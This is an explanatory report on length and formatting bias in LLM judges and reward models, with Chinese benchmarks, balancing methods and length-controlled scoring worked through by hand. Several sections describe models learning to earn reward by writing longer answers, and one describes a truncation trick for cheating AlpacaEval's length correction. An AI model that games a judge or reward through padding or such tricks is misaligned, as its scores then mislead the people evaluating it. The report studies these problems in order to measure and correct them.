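For length on open-ended prompts alone to explain its lead over gpt-3.5-turbo, chatglm-turbo would need an average bonus of 0.64 points per prompt. For its lead over erniebot-3.5, it would need 0.42 points, which GPT-4 as judge could give by adding one point to about two answers in five. The newer GPT-4 would need 1.9 points per prompt to explain its lead over the older one in the same way, which seems unlikely.

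In the more recent scores from the Qwen3 report, an average length bonus of 0.36 points on open-ended prompts would be enough to explain Gemini 2.5 Pro's lead over the largest Qwen3 model in reasoning mode. Explaining the whole gap between the best and worst reasoning models there would require a bonus of about 1.1 points.

These thresholds apply to the difference between two models' bonuses. If both models write equally long answers and the judge overrates both by half a point, their order does not change. The thresholds also assume that length has no effect in the other categories. If the judge rewards length throughout the language half of the benchmark, a bonus half as large would be enough to change the order.

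### DeepSeek-R1 and hidden reasoning

Length became harder to handle once models began writing out long reasoning before their answers. A judge that also sees the reasoning may be comparing several thousand tokens with a few hundred. In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave the judge only the model's final summary to avoid length bias.

They did so on two English benchmarks, AlpacaEval 2.0 and Arena-Hard, where GPT-4 Turbo compared pairs of answers. DeepSeek-R1 had a length-controlled win rate of 87.6% on AlpacaEval 2.0 and scored 92.3 on Arena-Hard. Their Chinese tests have checkable answers, and they report no AlignBench score, so their results do not show how this precaution would affect a Chinese ranking of open-ended answers.

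Hiding the reasoning is sensible because users mostly read the final answer, but it does not correct for final answers that are longer than a competitor's. The length-controlled win rate is meant to adjust for those. It rose from 62.1% to 87.6% in the last stage of training, so longer answers probably do not explain most of that improvement. Guo and colleagues describe no correction for length beyond hiding the reasoning on Arena-Hard, where the score rose from 75.6 to 92.3.

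On 24 January 2025, DeepSeek-R1 shared first place with OpenAI's o1 and a Gemini model in a version of Chatbot Arena's human-vote ranking that adjusts for length and formatting. Its high position evidently did not depend on those features alone.

### A Chinese leaderboard that adjusts for style

One Chinese leaderboard did change when its developers adjusted for length and formatting, although its scores come from human votes. *FlagEval-Arena* (Zheng, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) describes a website run by the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence where visitors compare two anonymous models' answers. The developers advertised it on WeChat and Douyin to reach people outside the AI field, and collected tens of thousands of votes. In a sample of about 2,000 text prompts, 68% asked for information and 13% asked for writing.

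The adjustment estimates how much of a model's success is associated with longer answers and with more headings, lists and bold text, and removes that part from its score. After the adjustment, the models' scores were closer together, with many in the same band. Some systems that wrote long or heavily formatted answers dropped from the top, but Zheng, Xuan and colleagues do not say which ones or how far. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) reports that adjusting for length also changed the order on the English leaderboard AlpacaEval, generally in favour of proprietary models.

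Zheng, Xuan and colleagues warn that the FlagEval result is only a correlation, and that the well-formatted answers they read also tended to be more comprehensive and considerate. The result therefore doesn't show that the voters were wrong to prefer these systems. If better models usually write longer answers, adjusting for length will remove some of the credit they deserve.

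## How does a judge's bias reach the reward model?

A judge's preference for length can reach a reward model through its training labels or through the benchmark developers use to choose between reward models. Sometimes developers use the judge's own score as the reward. The best Chinese evidence is about labels. Reward models trained on GPT-4o's labels agreed with Chinese annotators less often than one trained on far fewer human labels. Balancing GPT-4o's labels by length closed about a fifth of that gap, while filtering them with a model trained on human labels closed most of it.

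### Labels, model selection and direct rewards

A reward model trained on a judge's verdicts can learn the judge's preference for padding. DPO does not necessarily avoid this problem. Hou and colleagues used ChatGLM's reward model to help build their DPO pairs, so a bias in that model could affect both of their training methods.

A slight preference in the labels can become a strong one in the reward model. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) trained reward models on three English datasets. In one, WebGPT, people had preferred the longer answer in only 55.7% of pairs. Yet when the reward model scored eight answers to the same prompt, its scores correlated with length at 0.72 on average. The model had learned to predict only a minority of its training pairs with confidence, and in most of those the longer answer had won. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) looks for this kind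 of amplification by comparing how strongly a feature predicts people's choices with how strongly it predicts a reward model's.

A judge can also influence a reward model without labelling anything. Developers may train several reward models, use each one to train a chat model, and keep the one whose chat model does best on a benchmark. Even if the reward models all learned from the same human labels, they may differ in how much they reward length. If the benchmark's judge favours long answers, the reward models that reward length more have an advantage. The same applies when developers use the benchmark to decide when to stop training or how to filter their data.

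A judge's bias affects the chat model directly when the judge supplies the reward itself, as in parts of the training of Qwen3 and Hunyuan-TurboS. *MiniMax-M1* (2025), about a Chinese reasoning model, reports that its judges preferred longer outputs regardless of reasoning quality. Testing and correcting the judges beforehand often failed to prevent length bias during training, so the developers monitored length throughout and recalibrated the judge when the model began to earn reward by writing more. A judge that seems neutral on ordinary answers may still favor length in the answers a model writes after thousands of training steps on that judge's rewards.

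### How best-of-32 turns a length bonus into longer answers

Suppose a chat model writes 32 answers to one prompt and a reward model picks the best. The answers vary in quality (Q) and length (L), which are independent and normally distributed, and both are measured in standard deviations from their averages. The reward model sees quality perfectly but adds a bonus for length:

score = Q + 0.5 × L

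The standard deviation of this score is √(1² + 0.5²) = 1.118. The highest of 32 draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.07 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning score averages 2.07 × 1.118 = 2.314. Quality accounts for 80% of the score's variance and the length bonus for 20%, and the winning score divides in the same proportions:

winner's quality = 0.8 × 2.314 = 1.85

winner's length = 0.2 × 2.314 / 0.5 = 0.93

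An unbiased reward model would pick answers of average length with a quality of 2.07. The bonus therefore reduces the gain in quality by only about a tenth but makes the chosen answers almost a standard deviation longer. If answers average 400 characters with a standard deviation of 120, the chosen ones average about 510. A developer could easily overlook the added length, because the answers are still much better than before.

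In practice, longer answers are often better, so even an unbiased reward model would tend to pick them. Reward models also make other mistakes that reduce the gain in quality. PPO can increase length more than best-of-n because it changes the chat model itself, although developers usually penalise the model for moving too far from its starting point.

### Why a similar judge misses the problem

Now let a judge with the same length bonus grade the winning answers.

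| Reward model that picked the answers | Quality | Length | Judge's mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | 2.07 | 0 | 2.07 |
| With a length bonus of 0.5 | 1.85 | 0.93 | 2.31 |

The judge ranks the biased reward model first, even though that model picked worse answers. Removing the bias would therefore appear to make the reward model worse on this benchmark.

A judge can get the order wrong even if its bias is weaker than the reward model's. In this example, any judge with a length bonus above about 0.24 does so, and switching to a judge with half the bias would not help. Human graders who liked padding that much would also get the order wrong. Publishing the average answer length next to the score would at least give readers a reason to look more closely.

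### GPT-4o's labels against human labels

Wen and colleagues trained reward models on different parts of their Chinese Cheems data, starting each time from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. They tested the models on CheemsBench, where people had ranked the answers. The overall score is the average of the share of pairs that the model orders as people did and the share of prompts on which it orders every pair correctly.

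| Training labels | Overall score | Pairs correct, public prompts | Pairs correct, user requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.549 | 77.8% | 74.3% |
| GPT-4o, balanced by length | 0.571 | 79.0% | 76.8% |
| GPT-4o, filtered by a model trained on human labels | 0.632 | 83.7% | 82.1% |
| GPT-4o, filtered and balanced | 0.634 | 83.7% | 82.6% |
| People | 0.647 | 85.2% | 82.3% |
| People, plus GPT-4o filtered and balanced | 0.657 | 85.7% | 83.2% |

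GPT-4o's unprocessed labels did worst, even though they outnumbered the human labels almost nine to one. Balancing them by length added 0.022. Balancing also discards good labels and leaves wrong ones among the pairs it keeps, so this gain doesn't show that length causes a fifth of GPT-4o's mistakes.

Filtering added 0.083. Balancing the filtered labels then added only 0.002, which could easily be chance, since Wen and colleagues ran each experiment once. The filter may have already removed many of the labels in which GPT-4o overrated length, or most of GPT-4o's mistakes may have little to do with length. Counting how often the longer answer won among the removed labels would help decide between these explanations.

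A reward model trained on the human labels had an advantage on CheemsBench, because annotators made both the labels and the benchmark under the same guidelines, which discourage redundant information. The model could score well there partly by learning one team's preferences. But it also scored higher than a model trained on GPT-4o's unprocessed labels on the English RewardBench (89.7% against 82.2%), which that team did not label, so shared preferences are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

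### Which benchmark finds the better reward model?

Wen and colleagues also tested how well different benchmarks predict a reward model's usefulness. They had 26 open reward models pick the best of 32 answers in three tests. In the first, Qwen2-72B-Instruct answered 87 Chinese prompts, and people marked whether each answer beat a fixed answer from the same model. In the other two, the smaller Qwen2-7B-Instruct answered questions from MT-bench and a Chinese version of it, and GPT-4o judged the answers.

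CheemsBench predicted the results better with human labels than with GPT-4o's labels, in both Chinese and English. It also predicted them better than RewardBench did. A laboratory that used GPT-4o's labels to choose between these reward models would have been more likely to pick a poor one.

Even on the two MT-bench tests, which GPT-4o judged, human labels predicted the marks better than GPT-4o's own labels did. This is surprising, because GPT-4o's labels should have done best if a shared preference for length had dominated. GPT-4o's labels contradicted one another more often than people's did, and this inconsistency may have mattered more than any shared bias. The experiment is good evidence for using human labels but weak evidence about length. A judge similar to the labeller can hide a length bias, as in the best-of-32 example, but this study doesn't show how often that happens.

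### ChatGLM's length buckets

ChatGLM's reward model learned from 221,866 human comparisons. Hou and colleagues were concerned that it would learn the annotators' preference for long answers, so they used a method called bucket-based length balancing:

1. Calculate the difference in length between the two answers in each pair, in tokens.
2. Put pairs with similar differences into the same bucket.
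3. Within each bucket, equalise the number of pairs in which the longer answer won and the number in which it lost.

Wen and colleagues used a simpler method for the Cheems data. They split the pairs by whether the longer answer won, then discarded pairs from the larger group. The invented example below applies both methods to 1,000 pairs and assumes that the bucket method also discards pairs at random. Each cell gives the number of pairs won by the longer answer, then the number won by the shorter one.

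| Difference in length | Original pairs | After bucket balancing | After two-group balancing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 50 tokens | 200 / 200 | 200 / 200 | 133 / 200 |
| 51 to 200 tokens | 220 / 130 | 130 / 130 | 147 / 130 |
| Over 200 tokens | 180 / 70 | 70 / 70 | 120 / 70 |
| Total | 600 / 400 | 400 / 400 | 400 / 400 |

Both methods discard 200 pairs, but not the same ones. Two-group balancing discards 67 pairs from the first row, where there was no imbalance, and too few from the last row, where the longer answer still wins 63% of the time. A reward model could still learn from these data that a much longer answer is usually better. If the length differences in the three rows average 25, 125 and 300 tokens, the winning answers were originally 44 tokens longer on average than the losing ones. Two-group balancing reduces this gap to 19 tokens and bucket balancing reduces it to zero.

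Hou and colleagues point out that narrower buckets work better. In a wide bucket such as "over 200 tokens", the longer answer might be 400 tokens longer in the pairs it won and only 250 tokens longer in the pairs it lost, so equalizing the number of wins and losses would still leave a length gap. However, very narrow buckets contain few pairs, and if the longer answer won every pair in a bucket, or lost every pair, balancing discards them all.

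Neither method corrects a wrong label. Suppose that in 80 of the 180 pairs in the last row, the longer answer won only because of its padding. Bucket balancing keeps 70 of the 180, and about 31 of those would still have the wrong label. It would also discard many pairs in which the longer answer was better. This may be why filtering helped more than balancing in the Cheems experiments. Bucket balancing can also erase a sensible preference against very long answers. The Cheems annotators tended to reject answers much longer than the alternative, and equalising the counts in that bucket would remove this pattern from the reward model's training data.

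Hou and colleagues did not compare reward models trained with and without balancing, so its effect is untested. The larger of their two reward models agreed with people on 65% of test pairs, and they write that they could not eliminate its biases entirely. During PPO, they subtracted the reward of a reference answer from the reward of each new answer. This makes rewards comparable across prompts and stabilizes training, but it does not remove a length bonus, because it lowers the reward of every answer to a prompt by the same amount.

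The closest available test is in English. Singhal and colleagues balanced their three datasets in a similar way, with buckets 10 tokens wide.

| Dataset | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Correlation with length before | Correlation with length after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT (questions, human labels) | 61.5% | 52.6% | 0.72 | −0.13 |
| Stack (technical questions, upvotes) | 70.0% | 61.9% | 0.55 | −0.09 |
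| RLCD (conversations, synthetic labels) | 80.0% | 73.1% | 0.67 | 0.62 |

Balancing almost removed the correlation on two datasets and hardly changed it on the third. Accuracy fell on all three. Some of that loss is harmless, because the test labels also favour longer answers and a model that ignores length can't use it to predict them. But on WebGPT the balanced reward model was barely better than guessing.

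The chat models trained with these reward models also gave mixed results. On Stack, balancing reduced the average answer length from 257 tokens to 148, and the shorter answers won 57% of comparisons with those from ordinary PPO. On RLCD, the answers became only slightly shorter and won 44% of comparisons. ChatGLM's balancing could therefore have helped a lot or very little.

### COIG-P, where models both label and grade

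*COIG-P* describes about a million Chinese preference pairs made without human labelling. Fifteen models answered about 92,000 prompts. For each prompt, one of eight models, chosen at random, scored the answers from 1 to 10. A pair entered the dataset if one answer scored at least 2 points higher than the other. The researchers then trained chat models on the pairs with DPO and tested them on AlignBench, where the judge was GPT-4o, one of the eight models that had scored the answers.

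Like the three judges behind JudgerBenchV2, these eight models may share a preference for longer answers. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) makes a similar point about combining reward models, which often share systematic errors.

*COIG-P* does not report the lengths of the chosen and rejected answers or any check for length bias. The chosen answers may be longer, because chat requests supply 70% of the pairs and the scoring instructions for them describe an answer worth 9 or 10 as detailed (详尽). The pairs are public, so anyone could calculate the two average lengths.

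In one *COIG-P* example, the prompt is about how Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site, could become profitable. Before DPO, the model wrote one muddled paragraph. After DPO, it wrote six numbered points with bold headings, which *COIG-P* presents as better analysis and structure. The new answer is clearly easier to follow, but the example doesn't show whether the analysis improved or only the layout.

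Length alone does not seem to explain the AlignBench gains. One version of Qwen2-7B rose from 4.96 to 5.37. Its largest gain was 0.86 points, on open-ended questions, but after weighting, mathematics contributed 0.16 of the 0.41-point overall gain, more than the 0.13 from writing, open-ended questions and role play combined. The results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct look more like a length effect. Its overall score rose from 5.90 to 6.02, and it improved in writing and role play but got worse in professional knowledge and in both categories that test knowledge of language.

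The comparison with other Chinese datasets probably contains an error. It lists a score of 5.47 for the first of these models after training, but the whole row matches the results for a different model, Qwen2-7B-Instruct. The correct score seems to be 5.37, which is still higher than the best rival dataset's 5.11.

The researchers also used AlignBench to set the minimum score gap for the pairs in their data. They tried several gaps and chose 2 points because it gave the best results. If GPT-4o gives longer answers higher marks, this choice could have favoured length as well. They also compared training pairs selected by their own reward model with pairs selected by GPT-4o. The resulting chat models scored 5.26 and 5.32, and the researchers concluded that their reward model selects about as well as GPT-4o. GPT-4o also graded this test, so the scores would not reveal a preference for length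 that both selectors had learned.

The human checks in *COIG-P* were limited and may have missed such a fault. Three postgraduate students reviewed 240 pairs and agreed with the labels in about 91% of cases. Their task was to say whether the answer the models had chosen was better, and knowing the models' choice may have raised their agreement. The researchers also built a Chinese test for reward models, CRBench, from 1,040 of the pairs, keeping only those where the annotators agreed with the label. This makes the test's labels more reliable, but it removes the cases that would best reveal a length bias, where a model wrongly preferred a padded answer.

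### From a length-only reward to newer corrections

In 2023, Singhal and colleagues showed that a reward model sometimes added little beyond a preference for length. They trained small Llama models with PPO but replaced the reward model with a formula that scored answers only by how close they came to a target length. OpenAI models, standing in for human annotators, then compared the trained models' answers with those of the SFT model.

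| Dataset | Wins with ordinary reward model | Wins with length-only reward |
|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 58% | 56% |
| Stack | 58% | 59% |
| RLCD | 63% | 64% |

The simulated annotators may have favoured length, as Singhal and colleagues acknowledge, but that cannot be the whole explanation. On WebGPT, the length-only model's answers averaged 118 tokens, against 100 for the SFT model. Picking the longest of eight SFT answers gave even longer answers, at 141 tokens, but won only 48% of comparisons. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty for moving away from the SFT model discouraged repetition, so the model had to reach the target length with more descriptive text. The models were small and their reward models fairly inaccurate, so the result may not hold for current ones.

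Later researchers have tried to correct the reward model itself. The simplest correction subtracts a fixed amount for every token, but *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (2024) found that this can make a reward model prefer short answers. Its own method estimates the effect of length after training and removes it from the scores. This approach also worked for Markdown features, with smaller gains. *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences* (2025) combines balanced sampling with a length term in the reward model's training.

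Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, allowed for a nonlinear effect of length on reward. They first trained an ordinary reward model, then a small second model that predicts its scores from length alone. They then continued training the reward model to match human preferences while making its scores as unrelated as possible to those predictions. The predicted reward rose steadily up to about 100 tokens and then levelled off, so a fixed penalty per token would lower the scores of very long answers too much.

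They compared their method, FiMi-RM, with a fixed penalty and with ODIN, which trains separate outputs for quality and length and discards the length output. These are their results for Qwen2.5-7B on English data:

| Reward model | Accuracy when people chose the longer answer | Accuracy when people chose the shorter answer | Average length of best-of-8 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 80.7% | 56.9% | 148 tokens |
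| Fixed penalty | 79.8% | 59.0% | 144 tokens |
| ODIN | 78.6% | 59.5% | 115 tokens |
| FiMi-RM | 73.6% | 65.7% | 125 tokens |

Overall accuracy hardly changed (70.1% before the correction and 69.8% after), so a developer who looked only at that figure would have missed the improvement. When the researchers used the reward models to relabel pairs for DPO, FiMi-RM reduced the average answer from 254 tokens to 174, and the win rate against the SFT model, with GPT-4 as the judge, rose from 61.7% to 67.3%. This is encouraging because a judge that favours length should be less likely to choose shorter answers.

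A correction can also go too far. Zhao and colleagues note that people often have good reasons to want a detailed answer, so the right correlation between length and reward may not be zero. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that its corrected reward models rank shorter answers higher among 50 answers to the same prompt. This shows that the preference for length changed, but without human rankings of those answers, it does not show that the new order is better.

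*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) tested the 2024 calibration method with best-of-n, which compares answers to the same prompt. Across all the answers to a set of English prompts, calibration reduced the correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037. Within each prompt, however, the correlation became stronger for three of four recent reward models, this time in favour of short answers. On a set of mathematics problems, it became stronger for all four, in favour of long ones. A laboratory that corrects a Chinese reward model should therefore measure the correlation within each prompt, and separately for writing and mathematics.

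## How does length-controlled scoring work, and would it work on AlignBench?

Length-controlled scoring estimates the score a model would get if its answers were as long as a baseline's. Researchers developed it for AlpacaEval, an English benchmark, where it made scores much less sensitive to wordiness. A similar correction looks feasible for AlignBench's writing, role-play and open-ended prompts, but risky for mathematics and logic, where length and correctness are hard to separate. Researchers would also need Chinese readers' judgments to decide how much of the length effect to remove, because some of it is credit for real content.

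### The regression behind the corrected win rate

AlpacaEval has 805 instructions. For each one, GPT-4 Turbo compares the tested model's answer with a baseline answer, also from GPT-4 Turbo, and gives the probability that it prefers the tested model's. The average of these probabilities is the win rate. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* fits a logistic regression to them:

P(win) = 1 / (1 + e^−z)

z = model term + φ × tanh(d / s) + instruction term

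- The model term is the tested model's general strength relative to the baseline.
- d is the length of the model's answer minus the length of the baseline's, and s is the standard deviation of these differences.
- φ is the length coefficient. A positive φ means that the model tends to do better on the prompts where its answers are longer relative to the baseline's.
- The instruction term allows for the difficulty of each prompt. The baseline might be much stronger at coding than at anything else, for example, so a loss on a coding prompt says less about the tested model.

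Dividing by s puts the difference on a common scale. The function tanh then maps it onto an S-shaped curve that is nearly straight around zero and levels off at −1 and 1. Answers one, two and three standard deviations longer than the baseline's get values of 0.76, 0.96 and just under 1. Extra length can therefore change the verdict a lot at first, but it has almost no further effect once an answer is much longer than the baseline's.

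To get the corrected win rate, the developers set d to zero, which removes the length term, and average the resulting predictions over all 805 prompts. The result still behaves like a win rate: a model compared with itself gets 50%, and swapping the model and the baseline turns 40% into 60%, because reversing the sign of d reverses the sign of the tanh term without changing its size.

The developers estimate prompt difficulty once, from all the models, and then fit the other terms for each model separately. Adding a new model therefore doesn't change the older scores.

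### One prompt by hand

Suppose a model is slightly weaker than the baseline, with a model term of −0.2, and its length coefficient is 0.6. On a prompt of average difficulty, where the instruction term is zero, its answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's:

z = −0.2 + 0.6 × 0.76 = 0.26

P(win) = 1 / (1 + e^−0.26) = 56%

Removing the length term gives z = −0.2 and a win probability of 45%, so the model goes from likely to win on this prompt to likely to lose. If its answer had been one standard deviation shorter than the baseline's, its predicted chance of winning would have been 34%, and the correction would have raised it to the same 45%.

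The regression can estimate φ only if the model's length relative to the baseline varies across prompts. If a model always writes about 1,000 characters more than the baseline, give or take 200, then d / s is around 5 on every prompt and tanh is always close to 1. The length term is practically a constant, and the regression can't separate it from the model's strength, so a model that is long-winded on every prompt could keep much of its length bonus.

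The S-shaped curve also can't turn downwards, so it would miss the Cheems annotators' dislike of answers far longer than the alternative, and the slight fall in reward that Zhao and colleagues sometimes found for the longest English answers.

### Results on the English leaderboard

To test the correction, the developers told models either to be as concise as possible or to answer in as much detail as possible. A good correction should reduce the effect of this instruction on a model's score.

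| Model | Win rate: concise / standard / detailed | Length-controlled: concise / standard / detailed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (the baseline) | 22.9 / 50.0 / 64.3 | 41.9 / 50.0 / 51.6 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7 / 18.3 / 24.6 | 23.0 / 23.7 / 23.2 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 / 15.7 / 24.4 | 18.2 / 25.3 / 30.3 |

The correction almost removed the effect for Mixtral, but Claude 2.1 still gained 5 points from writing more. The remaining gain may be leftover bias, or the detailed answers may have been better.

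As of 2024, the correction also raised the rank correlation with human votes on Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models. The improvement could be due to chance (p = 0.07). It is a little surprising, since Arena voters like long answers too. One explanation is that length raised GPT-4 Turbo's ratings more than it raised voters'. Another is that some developers had tuned their models to AlpacaEval, which would have inflated their win rates there but not on the Arena. Open models trained on preferences fell the most in rank, which fits the second explanation.

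Qwen1.5-72B-Chat wrote about a quarter less than the baseline. Length-controlled scoring raised its win rate from 26.5% to 36.6% and moved it up five ranks. A preference-tuned version of Yi-34B, another Chinese model, wrote slightly more than the baseline and fell eight ranks.

### The guard against deliberate truncation

A developer could try to cheat the correction by cutting most of a model's answers to a few characters, leaving whole only those that are about as long as the baseline's and much better. The model would then win at equal length and lose when its answers are short, so the regression would attribute the losses to shortness.

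With GPT-4's answers, this produced a raw win rate of 3.7%, as it should for mostly useless answers, but a corrected rate of 25.9%. The correction therefore includes a weak penalty on large values of φ, so that the regression attributes poor results to the model's weakness as far as it can and to length only for what remains. The penalty hardly affected honest models and lowered the cheating model's score to 12.2%, which is still more than three times its raw win rate.

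The same paper compares two simpler corrections. A length-balanced win rate averages the model's win rate on prompts where it wrote more than the baseline with its win rate on prompts where it wrote less. A length-normalised win rate divides the raw win rate by a function of the average difference in length.

| Score | Correlation with Arena votes | Sensitivity to "concise" and "detailed" instructions | Points gained by truncation |
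|---|---|---|---|
| Raw win rate | 0.94 | 26% | 0.0 |
| Length-controlled | 0.98 | 10% | 8.5 |
| Length-normalised | 0.96 | 15% | 3.6 |
| Length-balanced | 0.95 | 15% | 40.8 |

Balancing is easy to cheat because a handful of good long answers can make up one of the two groups and count for half the score. The length-normalised score does rather well for a crude method, and truncating answers affects it less than it affects the regression.

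### Matching lengths before judging

A benchmark can also compare answers of similar length from the start, instead of correcting verdicts afterwards. In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 write answers to AlpacaEval's instructions in five length ranges, from 0–200 to 800–1,000 words. The judge then compared each model's answer with the GPT-4 answer from the same range.

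They used this to check how much of DPO's benefit depends on length, and found that most of it remained after matching. For the largest TÜLU 2 model, DPO raised the ordinary win rate by 8.3 points and the matched win rate by 7.0. For the smallest, the gains were 4.7 and 3.2 points.

Length matching would take a lot of work on AlignBench, because people would have to check 3,415 answers if each of the 683 prompts had five references. Also, a short factual answer such as "1896" can't be extended to 800 characters without adding facts that the question did not ask for.

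An easier option is to ask the tested models for a set length, but they are bad at following such instructions. *LIFEBench* (2025) tested 26 models on length instructions, and 23 of them scored below 60 out of 100 when asked for an exact length. Nearly all did worse in Chinese than in English, and most tended to write too much in Chinese. An upper limit is more realistic, since 19 of the models scored above 90 with "at most" instructions. *Length Controlled Generation for Black-box LLMs* (2024) uses a win rate in which an answer over the limit automatically loses. However, a limit changes what the benchmark measures, because choosing a sensible length without being told is part of writing a good answer.

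### Penalties and instructions to the judge

Another option is to subtract a fixed penalty per token, as some developers do with reward models, or to divide the score by the answer's length. Zhao, Winata and colleagues (2024) discuss both in *RainbowPO* as ways to keep DPO from producing wordy models. Dividing by length can work well in training, but it would badly distort AlignBench marks, because a four-character answer such as "1896" with a mark of 8 would get 2 points per character, far more than any essay could. A fixed penalty is less extreme, but someone has to choose its size, and it would lower a model's mark for writing a long story even when the user asked for one.

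Telling the judge to ignore length is easy, but the evidence from Chinese data is discouraging. GPT-4o had this instruction when it labelled the Cheems data, and the answers it chose were still 16% longer than those it rejected.

Other changes to the prompt can make a judge more accurate without reducing its length bias. In *Judging the Judges*, Claude Sonnet 4's agreement with human labels rose by 11.5 percentage points when it scored five criteria, reasoned step by step and judged each pair in both orders. With the same setup, its slight preference for shorter answers became a slight preference for longer ones. A benchmark designer could reasonably adopt this setup but would still need to correct for length.

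### Style control on arenas

Chatbot Arena also uses a regression, but applies it to human votes. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) explains the method, called style control, which adjusts for length and formatting. It adds a term for each of these features to the regression that estimates the models' strengths from their wins and losses. FlagEval-Arena uses the same adjustment.

LMSYS, which ran the Arena, measures length differently from AlpacaEval:

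relative length = (length A − length B) / (length A + length B)

A 20-token difference is trivial between answers of 500 and 520 tokens, but large between answers of 20 and 40. This formula gives 0.02 in the first case and 0.33 in the second. It also levels off by itself, since its value always stays between −1 and 1.

Length had the largest effect, with a coefficient of 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, the next largest. After the adjustment, GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th to 11th and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 6th to 4th. LMSYS warns that the method cannot account for everything that makes an answer both longer and better, such as a worked explanation to a reasoning question.

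The same approach works on a judge's verdicts. In *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024), which describes Arena-Hard, style control reduced the correlation between a model's score and its average length from 0.364 to 0.193 when GPT-4 Turbo was the judge.

### What Chinese leaderboards do

Zheng, Xuan and colleagues compare the style-control coefficients from FlagEval-Arena with those from a sample of LMSYS's data.

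| Feature | Chatbot Arena | FlagEval-Arena |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.191 | 0.231 |
| Headings | 0.043 | 0.156 |
| Lists | 0.010 | 0.077 |
| Bold text | −0.001 | 0.170 |

On FlagEval-Arena, a one-unit increase in the length feature shifts an even match to about 56% to 44%. Formatting matters much more there than on Chatbot Arena, so a correction for Chinese that covered only length would miss a good part of the effect. On the paper's March 2025 leaderboard, correction moved OpenAI's o1-mini and the Chinese model Nanbeige2-Turbo from joint first to joint third, and Tencent's Hunyuan-Turbo from third to joint first.

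LMSYS announced in August 2024 that it would extend style control to all Arena categories, which would include Chinese. It is less clear whether Compass Arena and SuperCLUE, two other Chinese evaluation projects, adjust their rankings in this way.

No length-controlled version of AlignBench seems to have appeared. OpenCompass' *Subjective Evaluation Guidance*, a manual for a Chinese evaluation toolkit, explains how to run AlignBench with GPT-4 or CritiqueLLM as the judge but doesn't mention adjusting for length. The toolkit saves the judge's response to every answer, so laboratories that use it already have most of the data they would need to make a length-controlled version.

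### A possible version for AlignBench

The adaptation that follows is a new proposal, not a published method, and its numbers are invented unless a source is given. AlpacaEval's formula predicts wins, so it does not fit AlignBench's pointwise marks directly. An ordinary linear regression is the natural replacement:

mark = prompt effect + model effect + c × r + error

r = (L − B) / (L + B)

L is the length of the model's answer and B is the length of a fixed baseline model's answer to the same prompt. The prompt effect accounts for some prompts being harder or inviting longer answers, and the model effect accounts for some models being better. With both included, c measures whether a model's mark goes up when it writes more than usual on a prompt where other models don't.

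The corrected mark is the original mark minus c × r. If c is 1.5, an answer twice as long as the baseline's loses half a point. If a 600-character wedding toast had a mark of 7 and the baseline's toast was 400 characters, r would be 0.2 and the corrected mark would be 7 − 1.5 × 0.2 = 6.7. Averaging the corrected marks by category, with AlignBench's usual weights, gives a corrected total.

The choice of baseline model has little effect on the correction. For example, the score gap between a 600-character answer and a 400-character one changes by 0.2 × c if the baseline answer has 400 characters, and by 0.17 × c if it has 200. But the baseline answers should come from a model rather than from AlignBench's reference answers, which vary too much in length.

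ChatGLM's published lengths allow only a rough estimate of the correction, because they are averages over the whole benchmark. With each SFT model as the baseline, r is 0.15 for the 32B DPO model and 0.25 for the 6B one. If c is 1.5, length would explain 0.22 of the 0.84 points that the 32B model gained in the three open-ended categories, and 0.38 of the 0.40 points that the 6B model gained. For length to explain the 32B model's whole gain, doubling an answer's length would have to add 1.9 points to its score, which is hard to believe.

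### Short references such as "1896"

The Olympics question, where extra background earned a 9, is a good test of different ways to measure length. Suppose the baseline model answers 现代奥运会始于1896年。 ("The modern Olympics began in 1896."), which is 13 characters long. One model answers "1896" and gets 8. Another writes 60 characters, including background, and gets 9. The table compares three measures of length, each scaled so that going from 400 to 800 characters is worth half a point.

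| Measure of length | Corrected mark for "1896" | Corrected mark for the longer answer |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in characters, through tanh (s = 300) | 8.0 | 8.9 |
| Relative length, r | 8.8 | 8.0 |
| Relative length, after adding 50 characters to every answer | 8.1 | 8.6 |

AlpacaEval's measure hardly corrects for length here, because 47 extra characters are few compared with the length of an essay. The relative measure overcorrects, giving the bare-number answer a large bonus for being shorter than an already short baseline. Adding 50 characters to every length before comparing them is a crude compromise, but it gives reasonable corrections for both short and long answers.

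None of the three distinguishes the correct answer, Athens, from the wrong number of countries, so an answer with 47 characters of accurate background would lose exactly as much.

### Mathematics and logic

In mathematics, a full solution is longer than a bare result and often deserves a better mark, but the regression would remove some of that credit. It can also reward length. Models often ramble on problems they can't solve, and if long answers are mostly failed ones, c is negative. With c at −2, a wrong answer three times as long as the baseline's would gain a whole point.

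One remedy is to estimate c only from answers whose final result is right. This requires checking the result against the reference without using the judge's correctness mark, since the judge may be more lenient towards a long solution, as GPT-4 was with the integral under the general prompt.

It would be simpler to leave the mathematics and logic half of AlignBench uncorrected, and some evidence suggests this would do little harm. In *Correct Looks Better*, Remeli and Hardt (2026) had LLM judges compare models' answers in pairs on five English benchmarks with known solutions, which the judges did not see. On four of the five, the judges' rankings were close to the true accuracy rankings, with 6% to 9% of model pairs in the wrong order. Correcting for length, formatting and the judge's preference for its own model family changed the rankings only slightly.

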